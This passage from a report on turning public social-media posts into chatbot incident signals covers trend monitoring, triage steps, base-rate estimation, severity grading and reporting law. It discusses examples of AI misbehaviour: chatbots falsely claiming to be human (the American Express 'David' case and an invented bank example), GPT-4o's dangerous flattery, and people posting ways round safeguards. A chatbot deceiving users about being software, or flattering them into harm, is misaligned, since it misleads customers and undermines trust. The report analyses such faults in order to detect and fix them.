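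| Topic's new share of posts | Shortest wait for an alert |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 8 months |
| 4% | about 4 months |
| 20% | 2 weeks |
| 100% | 4 days |

PuLSE would need at least four days to detect a fault, even if every post on the forum were about it. When ChatGPT began producing gibberish in February 2024, OpenAI had fixed it by the next day. Dai and colleagues say they want to track long-run changes, and they distinguish their method from earlier ones that look for sudden bursts of discussion.

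The trend does not seem to depend on a few obsessive users or on one method of finding topics. About half of each day's posts came from people who had not posted on the forum before, and only 32 users wrote more than 50 posts. Two other standard methods produced largely similar topics, including therapy.

### Comparing seven chatbots

PuLSE covers one forum about one product. Li and colleagues studied discussions of seven chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) in 51 Reddit forums up to June 2025. A language model extracted each complaint and put it in one of seven categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, such as safety, privacy or fairness.

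Complaints about performance dominated overall, but each product also had what the researchers call a "risk fingerprint". Users associated ChatGPT more with concerns about safety and fairness, Gemini with privacy, and Claude with security. A monitor could use these profiles to judge what is normal for each product, since ten privacy complaints in a week might be routine for one chatbot and a warning sign for another.

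The profiles do not show which chatbot is safest, because users of different chatbots want different things from them and their forums attract different people. If many of Claude's users are programmers, for example, they may be more likely to notice and discuss a security problem. The study also pools two and a half years of posts, so a profile may reflect one bad month or a fault that the developer has since fixed.

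The researchers checked the sorting more directly than Shaffer Shane and colleagues could check their scores. They drew 200 entries at random, agreed on the right category for each, and found that the language model had chosen the same category for 87 percent of them. That accuracy is enough to identify the largest categories, but a few misplaced complaints can distort a small one.

### What happened when drug regulators tried this

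Medicine has a longer history of learning from public reports. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their incidents to reports made through Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients tell the medicines regulator about suspected side effects. Individual reports may be wrong, but together they can reveal a danger that trials missed.

WEB-RADR, a European research project, tested whether social media could reveal drug side effects. Its researchers collected Twitter and Facebook posts from 2012 to 2015 that mentioned any of 75 drugs, then checked whether standard statistical methods could pick out side effects that drug safety experts had already confirmed. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a real side effect above a false one, so random guessing would score 0.5. In results from 2018, the methods scored between 0.47 and 0.53 on the posts, and between 0.64 and 0.69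 on formal reports in the World Health Organization's database.

This is discouraging, but chatbots may be an easier case. A patient who takes five medicines and has a headache may blame the wrong one, whereas a screenshot usually shows the reply that the user is complaining about. Today's language models would probably also be better than the project's software at recognising symptoms in slang and misspelt messages.

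WEB-RADR also shows how to test a monitoring system fairly. It used a list of real side effects and a set of false ones, so researchers could count both misses and false alarms. The two chatbot studies had no such list. PuLSE's main success was finding one trend that its creators already knew about, and nobody knows how many of the 698 incidents on X were real. A similar test for chatbots would need dated examples of confirmed faults, along with rumours and forgeries from the same period. Researchers could then measure how many faults a system found before the developer acted, and how many false stories it flagged as real.

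### Which faults suit which method?

A single report is most useful when one genuine case is enough to justify action. If a chatbot tells a parent to give a baby a dangerous dose, the developer doesn't need a trend before it investigates. A trend might never appear anyway. On a forum with 107 posts a day, a new fault mentioned once every ten days would account for less than 0.1 percent of posts. PuLSE would need nearly seven years to raise an alert, even if nobody had ever mentioned the fault before. A search for individual cases could find the first post if its rubric included dangerous mistakes as well as scheming.

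Trend monitoring suits changes that a single conversation can't establish. One person calling ChatGPT a friend shows very little, but a steady rise in such posts over several months suggests that people are using it differently. The same applies to complaints about tone or quality that build up gradually, as long as enough people describe the problem in words. The harm must also develop slowly enough that a warning after several months is still useful.

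A simple alarm for unusual bursts of complaints would catch sudden, widespread faults much sooner than PuLSE. If complaints about gibberish on a forum jump from two an hour to two hundred, detecting the problem doesn't require a sparse autoencoder. However, the alarm would also go off for jokes and copycat posts.

Monitoring for some faults requires more than one method. A system that tracked topics might have detected the complaints about ChatGPT's flattery in spring 2025 as a gradual change in tone, but reviewers could easily have dismissed them as a matter of taste until the screenshot about medication showed that the flattery was dangerous.

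## How should a developer turn public posts into incident signals?

A monitoring system produces a list of suspicious posts, many of which will be jokes, copies or complaints about taste. The developer's staff have to find the real faults among them and deal with the worst first. This sorting, or triage, can follow eleven steps.

| Step | Evidence needed | Likely error | Who can do it, and what can block it |
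|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the post | Image, caption, web address, time, replies | Saving a late, cropped copy | Anyone, except where the image itself is illegal |
| Merge duplicates | The earliest post; matching images or wording | Counting copies as new cases, or merging different users' cases | Anyone |
| Ask the poster for a share link and consent | The whole conversation, settings, permission to read the records | Treating silence as proof of forgery | Anyone can ask, but only the user can consent |
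| Match the post to server logs | Account, time, exact words | Treating a missing chat as proof of forgery | Developer only; blocked if the chat is gone or the user refuses |
| Recover hidden context | System prompt, instructions, memory and web text as they stood that day | Using today's settings instead | Developer only, apart from settings the user can supply; blocked if nobody stored them |
| Rerun on the same model version | The full input and enough runs | Giving up after a few tries | Developer only, once the public version has changed |
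| Search traffic for similar cases | A sample of conversations and a tested detector | Counting false flags, or using the wrong denominator | Developer only; privacy rules limit what staff may read |
| Grade severity | The worst plausible harm, and who would suffer it | Confusing a shocking reply with a harmful one | Anyone, though only the developer can count the people affected |
| Decide | The findings so far, and the cost of acting | Waiting for certainty | Developer only |
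| Add the case to later tests | The original conversation and many variants | Testing only the exact words in the screenshot | Anyone can write a test, but only the developer can make a release depend on it |
| Tell the public | What staff checked, found and changed | A vague denial, or exposing the user | Anyone, but quoting a private chat needs consent |

"Developer" here means whoever runs the chatbot and holds its records. For a bank's assistant, that may be the bank, a supplier or both.

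Staff should also make a rough guess at severity as soon as they see a post. Otherwise a report of a dangerous medical answer could wait behind ten reports of bad jokes.

### Saving the post and contacting the user

Staff need to save the post quickly because users and companies delete posts, as xAI did with many of Grok's. They should look for the earliest copy, which is usually the sharpest and least cropped. When Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected posts from X, they removed usernames, display names and user IDs before showing the posts to reviewers, and used only language models that do not retain inputs for training. A developer needs the username to contact the user but can keep it in a separate file.

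Sexual images of children are an exception, because even possessing them as evidence can be illegal. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting faults in AI and found that few gave any guidance on this. Staff who find such a post should report it directly to the authorities that handle this material, without saving the image or sharing it with colleagues.

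When merging duplicates, staff should attach copies of an image to the first post and count them as one report. If five users each got the same bad answer in their own chats, staff should group the five conversations but keep a record of each, because together they are much better evidence than five copies of one image.

When messaging the user, the developer should ask for details the user can provide. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, since local laws differ, to repair a fault. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it on Anthropic's website and inside other companies' products. Most of the reporting forms in the comparison had a field only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. Few users will know the exact version, but they can usually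 say which app they were using and when, and the developer can work out the version from that.

The message should also ask the user not to delete the chat, because the developer may then lose its copy too.

A user may let an engineer read the conversation but not want the company to keep it, use it in tests or quote it in public. Asking for consent to each of these separately is better, because a user given a single all-or-nothing request may refuse everything.

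### Finding the cause

A developer who has the account name, the time and the user's permission can match the post to the logs with a simple search. Without them, staff would have to search everyone's chats, and might read those of several strangers who happened to get the same words from the chatbot. A developer should probably search this widely only for the most serious reports.

Once staff have the conversation, they can load it into the same model version with that day's system prompt and the user's settings, and run it many times. If the behaviour comes back, they can remove one element at a time. Suppose a chatbot insults the user in 40 of 100 runs with the user's custom instructions and in none of 100 without them. By the rule of three, the rate without the instructions is probably below 3 percent, so the instructions are at least part of the cause. The chatbot may still be misbehaving,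 since an insult is a reasonable response to "be rude to me" but not to "keep it short".

All this works only if the developer was already saving dated copies of its system prompts and settings before the post appeared.

### Finding out how common the fault is

One confirmed conversation shows that a fault exists. To learn how often it occurs, the developer has to look at other users' conversations, and most of those users have not agreed to have theirs read.

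Anthropic built Clio, a system that uses AI models to summarise millions of Claude conversations so that nobody has to read them one by one. *Clio* (2024) compares the results to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. A model extracts the main facts of each chat, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar chats and drops the small groups, and another model grades the summary of each remaining group from 1 to 5 for privacy.

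*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such summaries, gives a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one that Clio would drop. Dropping small groups protects people with unusual problems, but it also hides rare faults. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, a fault that occurred once in 100,000 would appear about 15 times, too few to form a group. And if Clio groups chats by what users asked for, a fault that turns up in recipes, tax questions and poems will be scattered across many groups.

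Staff triaging a public post already know which behaviour they are looking for, so they can write a detector for it and count how often it fires. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) did something similar with 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from one week in December 2025. It looked for signs that a conversation could distort the user's grasp of reality or weaken their control over their life in other ways. At the rates it found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day, or roughly one in 1,300, with a severe potential for distorting reality. A figure like this helps a developer tell whether a disturbing screenshot shows an isolated case or one of thousands a day. It counts conversations with the potential for harm, and the paper found lower rates of actual harm.

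The choice of denominator can greatly change how common a fault appears. In an invented example, a bank's chatbot has 2 million conversations a month. In 10,000 of them, the customer asks whether they are talking to a person, and the chatbot falsely says yes in 3,000. The false answer appears in 0.15 percent of all conversations, but in 30 percent of those where the customer asked. An engineer who saw only the 0.15 percent figure might wrongly conclude that the chatbot rarely answers this question falsely.

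The detector also makes mistakes. If *f* is the share of conversations it flags, *a* the share of real cases it catches and *b* the share of harmless conversations it flags by mistake, then

true rate ≈ (*f* − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)

If a detector flags 0.5 percent of traffic, catches 80 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 0.3 percent of other traffic, the true rate is likely about 0.25 percent. If it wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of other traffic, there might be no real cases.

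Finding *b* normally means reading some of the flagged chats. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which proposes a detector for replies that could cause psychological harm, recommends against doing this routinely. It suggests testing the detector on artificial conversations and on real ones from outside collections instead, but warns that the detector's probabilities may not carry over unchanged to live traffic. It also recommends running the detector only on the chatbot's replies, encrypting the results, restricting access to them and keeping them no longer than necessary. It warns against using a detection as evidence that any particular user came to harm.

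Some of these rules make triage harder. Telling a user to skip a blood thinner may or may not be dangerous, depending on what she said about her surgeon, and a detector that reads only replies will miss that context. A reasonable compromise is to follow the rules for most traffic and check the detector on conversations that users have agreed to share, though those users may not be typical.

### Why severity should count for more than views

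A post's view count is a poor guide to whether the chatbot's reply is real, and a worse guide to whether it could hurt anyone. A developer that reviewed posts in order of views would spend its time on insults and dark secrets before it reached replies that give wrong doses.

To grade severity, staff can ask how bad the worst plausible result would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how many people might get the same reply. Researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted harm to individuals graded separately from harm to society. For example, a wrong dose could kill one child, while a wrong polling date would do each voter very little harm but could change an election if a chatbot gave it to a million people.

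Each independent first-hand report adds evidence that a fault is real. A first-hand report comes from the person who had the conversation, and two reports are independent if neither led to the other. In another invented example, staff start with odds of 1 to 20 that a fault is real. They judge that a detailed first-hand report is three times as likely to appear if the fault is real as if it isn't. One such report raises the odds to 3 to 20, or a 13 percent chance. Five independent ones multiply the odds by 3 five times, to 243 to 20, or a 92 percent chance. A single report leaves the chance at 13 percent even if it gets ten million views.

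Outsiders often can't tell whether reports are independent, but the developer can look at the dates in its logs. If four users got the same bad answer before the first screenshot went viral, they can't have been copying it.

View counts still deserve some weight. If a post explains how to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, a large audience means more people will try it. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they urgently need to know whether a fault is already public, yet only two of the 12 systems included a question about this. A popular post may also need a prompt public answer even if the fault is trivial.

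Dai and colleagues limited the influence of popular posts when identifying topics in their three-year history of r/ChatGPT. They weighted each post by the logarithm of its net votes plus its comments, so a post with a total of 10,000 counted only twice as much as one with 100.

### Acting before the proof is in

For a grave and plausible report, waiting for proof can do more harm than a temporary precaution. Let *p* be the chance that the report is true, *h* the number of dangerous replies a day if it is, and *d* the number of days the investigation will take. Waiting then costs an expected

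*p* × *h* × *d* dangerous replies

A user might post a screenshot in which a chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a painkiller for a baby. Staff think there is a 20 percent chance that the fault is real. If it is, about 50 parents a day get the wrong dose, and the investigation will take three days. Waiting would expose an expected 30 babies to an overdose. The developer could instead have the chatbot send all such questions to a pharmacist or an official dosing table during the investigation. If 2,000 parents a day ask, 6,000 would have to take an extra step, which most people would think is reasonable.

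Such a precaution would turn out to be unnecessary four times out of five. Developers should expect this, because a developer that never takes an unnecessary precaution is probably waiting too long to act.

Temporary measures can also do harm. If a chatbot refuses every question about medicines, someone who can't reach a pharmacist at night is worse off. People could forge screenshots to get a feature they dislike switched off. A precaution should therefore cover only the reported behaviour and expire on a fixed date unless somebody renews it.

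The case of DPD's swearing chatbot shows that a company can shut a chatbot down quickly without much disruption. TweakTown quotes the parcel company as saying it "immediately disabled" the AI part of its support chat. DPD still had human agents, and Fortune (2024) reported that the chatbot seemed to be back online by the Monday. DPD had confirmed that the conversation was with its chatbot before disabling the AI, but it did not wait for a finished repair.

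### Gemini's threats and American Express's "David"

Two posts from 2026 show that ranking reports by reach can give a very different order from ranking them by evidence. One, a set of unverified Gemini screenshots about KFC, had passed 14.7 million views.

The other post is about an American Express customer service chat. In August a Reddit user posted screenshots of it in r/mildlyinfuriating, titled "Another AI 'human' chatbot". According to NDTV, the user had contacted the company about a double payment on a credit card. An agent called David said it was human when the user asked for proof. The user then asked for a three-line poem with five, seven and five syllables. David refused at first, but wrote one when the user explained that this was a haiku, then answered a series of absurd questions.

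The images spread on X from 18 August. In *This woman's Hurculean effort to break the spirit of an AI* (2026), The Poke was unsure whether the chat was with American Express. One commenter quoted in the article thought David was a person playing a joke on the customer. Another repeated the phrase "I can mikstakes", apparently from the chat. A person is more likely than a language model to type that, although a company could tell a chatbot to misspell words to seem human.

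Some evidence supports the idea that David was a person. NextDraft's *Human Resources* quotes a Bloomberg article about Lindsey, who answers questions from American Express customers for a contractor. She promises callers that she is human, coughs or giggles to show it, and asks if they would like her to say anything as proof. David's promise could have been just as sincere.

David could also have been a person using AI to write the replies. View from the Wing's *Airlines Are Using AI To Manufacture Empathy Instead Of Solving Problems* describes a support chat in which Cathay Pacific sent a passenger what looked like an internal note to an AI system. According to the article, a human agent was using a drafting tool and pasted in too much. If David worked the same way, he was telling the truth when he said "I'm human", even though AI wrote the haiku.

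The table takes both posts through the eleven steps.

| Step | Gemini and KFC | American Express |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Images and creator's watermark available | Images and Reddit post available; the user says they show only the beginning and end |
| Merge | Whether other users had similar chats is not known | The Reddit post, the copy on X and the two articles make one first-hand report |
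| Share link and consent | No link reported; whether Google asked is not known | No link reported; whether the company asked is not known |
| Server logs | Only Google could check; result not known | The company or its supplier could check; result not known |
| Hidden context | Settings and earlier turns not known | Middle of the chat, system prompt and supplier not known |
| Rerun | Anyone can repeat the question, but not with the user's settings | A customer can ask the same question, but may reach a different agent |
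| Base rate | Not known | Not known |
| Severity | Low if the user scripted a joke; higher if Gemini makes threats unprompted | Moderate: the company may be deceiving customers about who handles their money |
| Decide | Run a cheap test and ask the creator; restrict nothing yet | Check who answered; label automated replies in the meantime |
| Later tests | Repeated questions with default settings | "Are you human?" in many wordings |
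| Tell the public | Google had not commented when Business Today reported on the post | NDTV's article gives no reply from the company |

The American Express post deserves attention first, even if far fewer people saw it. It makes a precise claim that the company could probably settle in minutes by checking whether an employee was logged in to that chat. The problem may also extend beyond one conversation, because if David was software instructed to pass as a person, every customer who asked may have got the same false answer. The haiku is much weaker evidence than the login record, because an employee could write one too.

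The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If David was a chatbot, the company should change the chatbot's instructions. If he was an employee with a drafting tool, the company should decide what to tell customers about the tool. If he was just a patient human, there is no chatbot fault, and the company could say so. A label that tells customers when software is replying would cost little and do no harm in any of these cases, so the company can add one before it has the result.

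In a comment quoted by both outlets, someone said that Sony's chatbot also denied being AI, then solved maths problems. American Express staff should not add this comment to their count, since it concerns another company. But if both companies use the same supplier, the comment would be relevant to that supplier.

### Testing the repair and reporting the result

After fixing a problem, the developer should keep the case as a permanent test. Amazon's correction to Alexa's chemtrails answer failed within days when someone worded the question differently, so the test should include many wordings and run each several times. It should also include harmless questions on the same subject, because otherwise a chatbot that has stopped discussing medicines would pass every test about dangerous doses.

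Developers can also test a repair by running the simulation that OpenAI uses before releasing a model on recent conversations. After release, they can repeat the measurement on live traffic to see whether the fault has become as rare as they predicted. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on the method, examined kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. In 8 of 11 comparisons, the simulation's estimate was closer to the new model's real rate than the old model's rate was. A developer can therefore often check before release that a repair has fixed a fault revealed by a screenshot, as long as the fault is common enough to appear in the sample.

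In its public statement, the company should explain what staff searched and what they found. "We found the conversation, the user had not scripted it, and about one in 4,000 similar questions got the same answer until Tuesday" is far more informative than "we take these reports seriously". If an image was forged, the company should identify which one, which Google did not do with its AI Overviews. Staff should also reply to the person who posted the screenshot, who has helped the company and may notice the next fault too.

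### Why people post instead of reporting

If users reported faults directly to the developer, staff wouldn't have to find the post and trace the user. The main developers have several channels for such reports. Longpre and colleagues describe the following forms as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026.

| Channel | What it accepts | Required answers | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
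| OpenAI's content form | Replies that break its policies | 6 to 9 | No |
| OpenAI's security form, run by Bugcrowd | Security weaknesses | 4 | No |
| Anthropic's form, run by HackerOne | Security weaknesses | 5 | Yes |
| Google's AI reward programme | Security weaknesses, including some attacks through prompts | 8 or 9 | No |

Many of these channels are meant for security researchers. Some developers pay for reports through bounty programmes, but these often exclude harmful content, bias and misinformation. Anthropic's bounty for safety faults was by invitation only. Someone whose chatbot recommends a dangerous dose has probably found a more serious fault than many that earn security bounties, yet may get no reward. Even researchers who study AI faults were often unaware of the channels, and the paper gives this confusion as one reason people post ways round the safeguards on social media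 instead of reporting them.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argued for a standard form for reporting flaws, and FLARE-AI is a working version. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse. The answers determine what comes next. Six answers are compulsory, and users can give up to 30. They can then send the same report to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once.

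Sending a report to several places matters because different chatbots can share a fault. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests centres that pass reports on by subject, so that Meta, for example, would automatically get any report labelled with the name of its Llama 3.3 model. There is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

FLARE-AI's designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and watched security researchers use early versions to report flaws they had found. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. It is also uncertain whether ordinary users will fill in any form when they can post a screenshot in ten seconds and get sympathy for it. Staff could therefore fill in the form from the public post and ask the user only for missing details.

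### Adding up the reports

Developers who handle each complaint separately can miss patterns. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which people report specific experiences with one AI product, an organisation combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action.

The paper contrasts two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank, which has to respond. Researchers have found worrying trends in these complaints, but the paper identifies no new law or enforcement action that resulted from them. Analysts use the vaccine reporting system VAERS to look for side effects that are reported more often than expected. When doctors noticed heart inflammation after some Covid-19 vaccinations, later analysis of VAERS reports helped to show that the risk was concentrated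 in younger men. Analysts could see this only because the reports included each patient's age and sex.

This suggests that chatbot developers should keep the version, language and kind of request with every merged report, even when the report is too weak to act on alone. They might then find that ten vague complaints about medical answers all came from people writing in Portuguese.

The developer should also decide in advance what will trigger an investigation. For example, it might commit to opening one within a day if five independent first-hand reports of the same serious behaviour arrive in a week. Such a threshold would have made it harder for OpenAI to explain away complaints about the flattering version of GPT-4o, though it would not have prevented the launch.

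Organised groups can flood such a system with false reports, as they do with reviews of films and games. A fixed threshold makes this easier, so the developer should count only reports that it has traced to real conversations. Many harmed users will never report anything, so counting reports can't replace searching the chatbot's traffic.

### When the law requires a report

A confirmed incident does not automatically trigger a legal duty to report it, because the laws define incidents more narrowly. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident. Serious incidents include those that lead to death, grave damage to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. These deadlines apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, and most public chatbots are not in that class.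 Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

The 15 days start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so slow triage could use up most of them. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can also complain directly to a national authority.

In California, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law mainly concerns disasters, such as a death caused by a model that its developer no longer controls, so the KFC joke and David's claim to be human are far too minor to qualify. Members of the public can also report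 critical safety incidents to the same office.

### Should developers judge their own failures?

The developer controls the logs, decides what counts as severe and benefits if a report is dismissed, so there is good reason to distrust its verdict. Dai and colleagues, who propose combined reporting, accept that a company running its own system might define the problem too narrowly, ignore the results or keep them secret. Chipotle denied that its chatbot could write code, but a company's denial may do little to settle whether a report is true.

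Outsiders couldn't do the whole job either. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see real conversations, which are private. An outside body could preserve posts, merge them and contact users, but it couldn't search the logs, calculate a base rate or fix anything. It may also run out of money. The paper on combined reporting mentions UberCheats, a now-defunct browser extension for checking Uber's payments to drivers.

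Outsiders can gather evidence without a company's help. Mozilla recruited YouTube users to report recommended videos they regretted watching, and found that many of these videos broke YouTube's rules. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether the study had led it to change anything. FairFare, a similar project on ride-hailing drivers' pay, contributed to legislation. Outside evidence seems to work best when someone other than the company can act on it.

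A better arrangement would divide the work. The developer would do the steps that need its records, and an independent body would receive a copy of each serious report on the day it arrived, so that the developer could not later lose the report or change its date. The developer would have to give a reason for closing each case, and an auditor could check a random sample of closed cases. If the auditor checked 60 and found no real faults, the share of wrongly closed cases would probably be below 5 percent.

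Users can agree to let the auditor read their conversations too, which makes privacy less of an obstacle to such an audit. The base rate is harder to check because it depends on the chats of people who haven't been asked for permission. To check it, the auditor could supply its own detector, watch the developer run it on live traffic, and keep only the counts.
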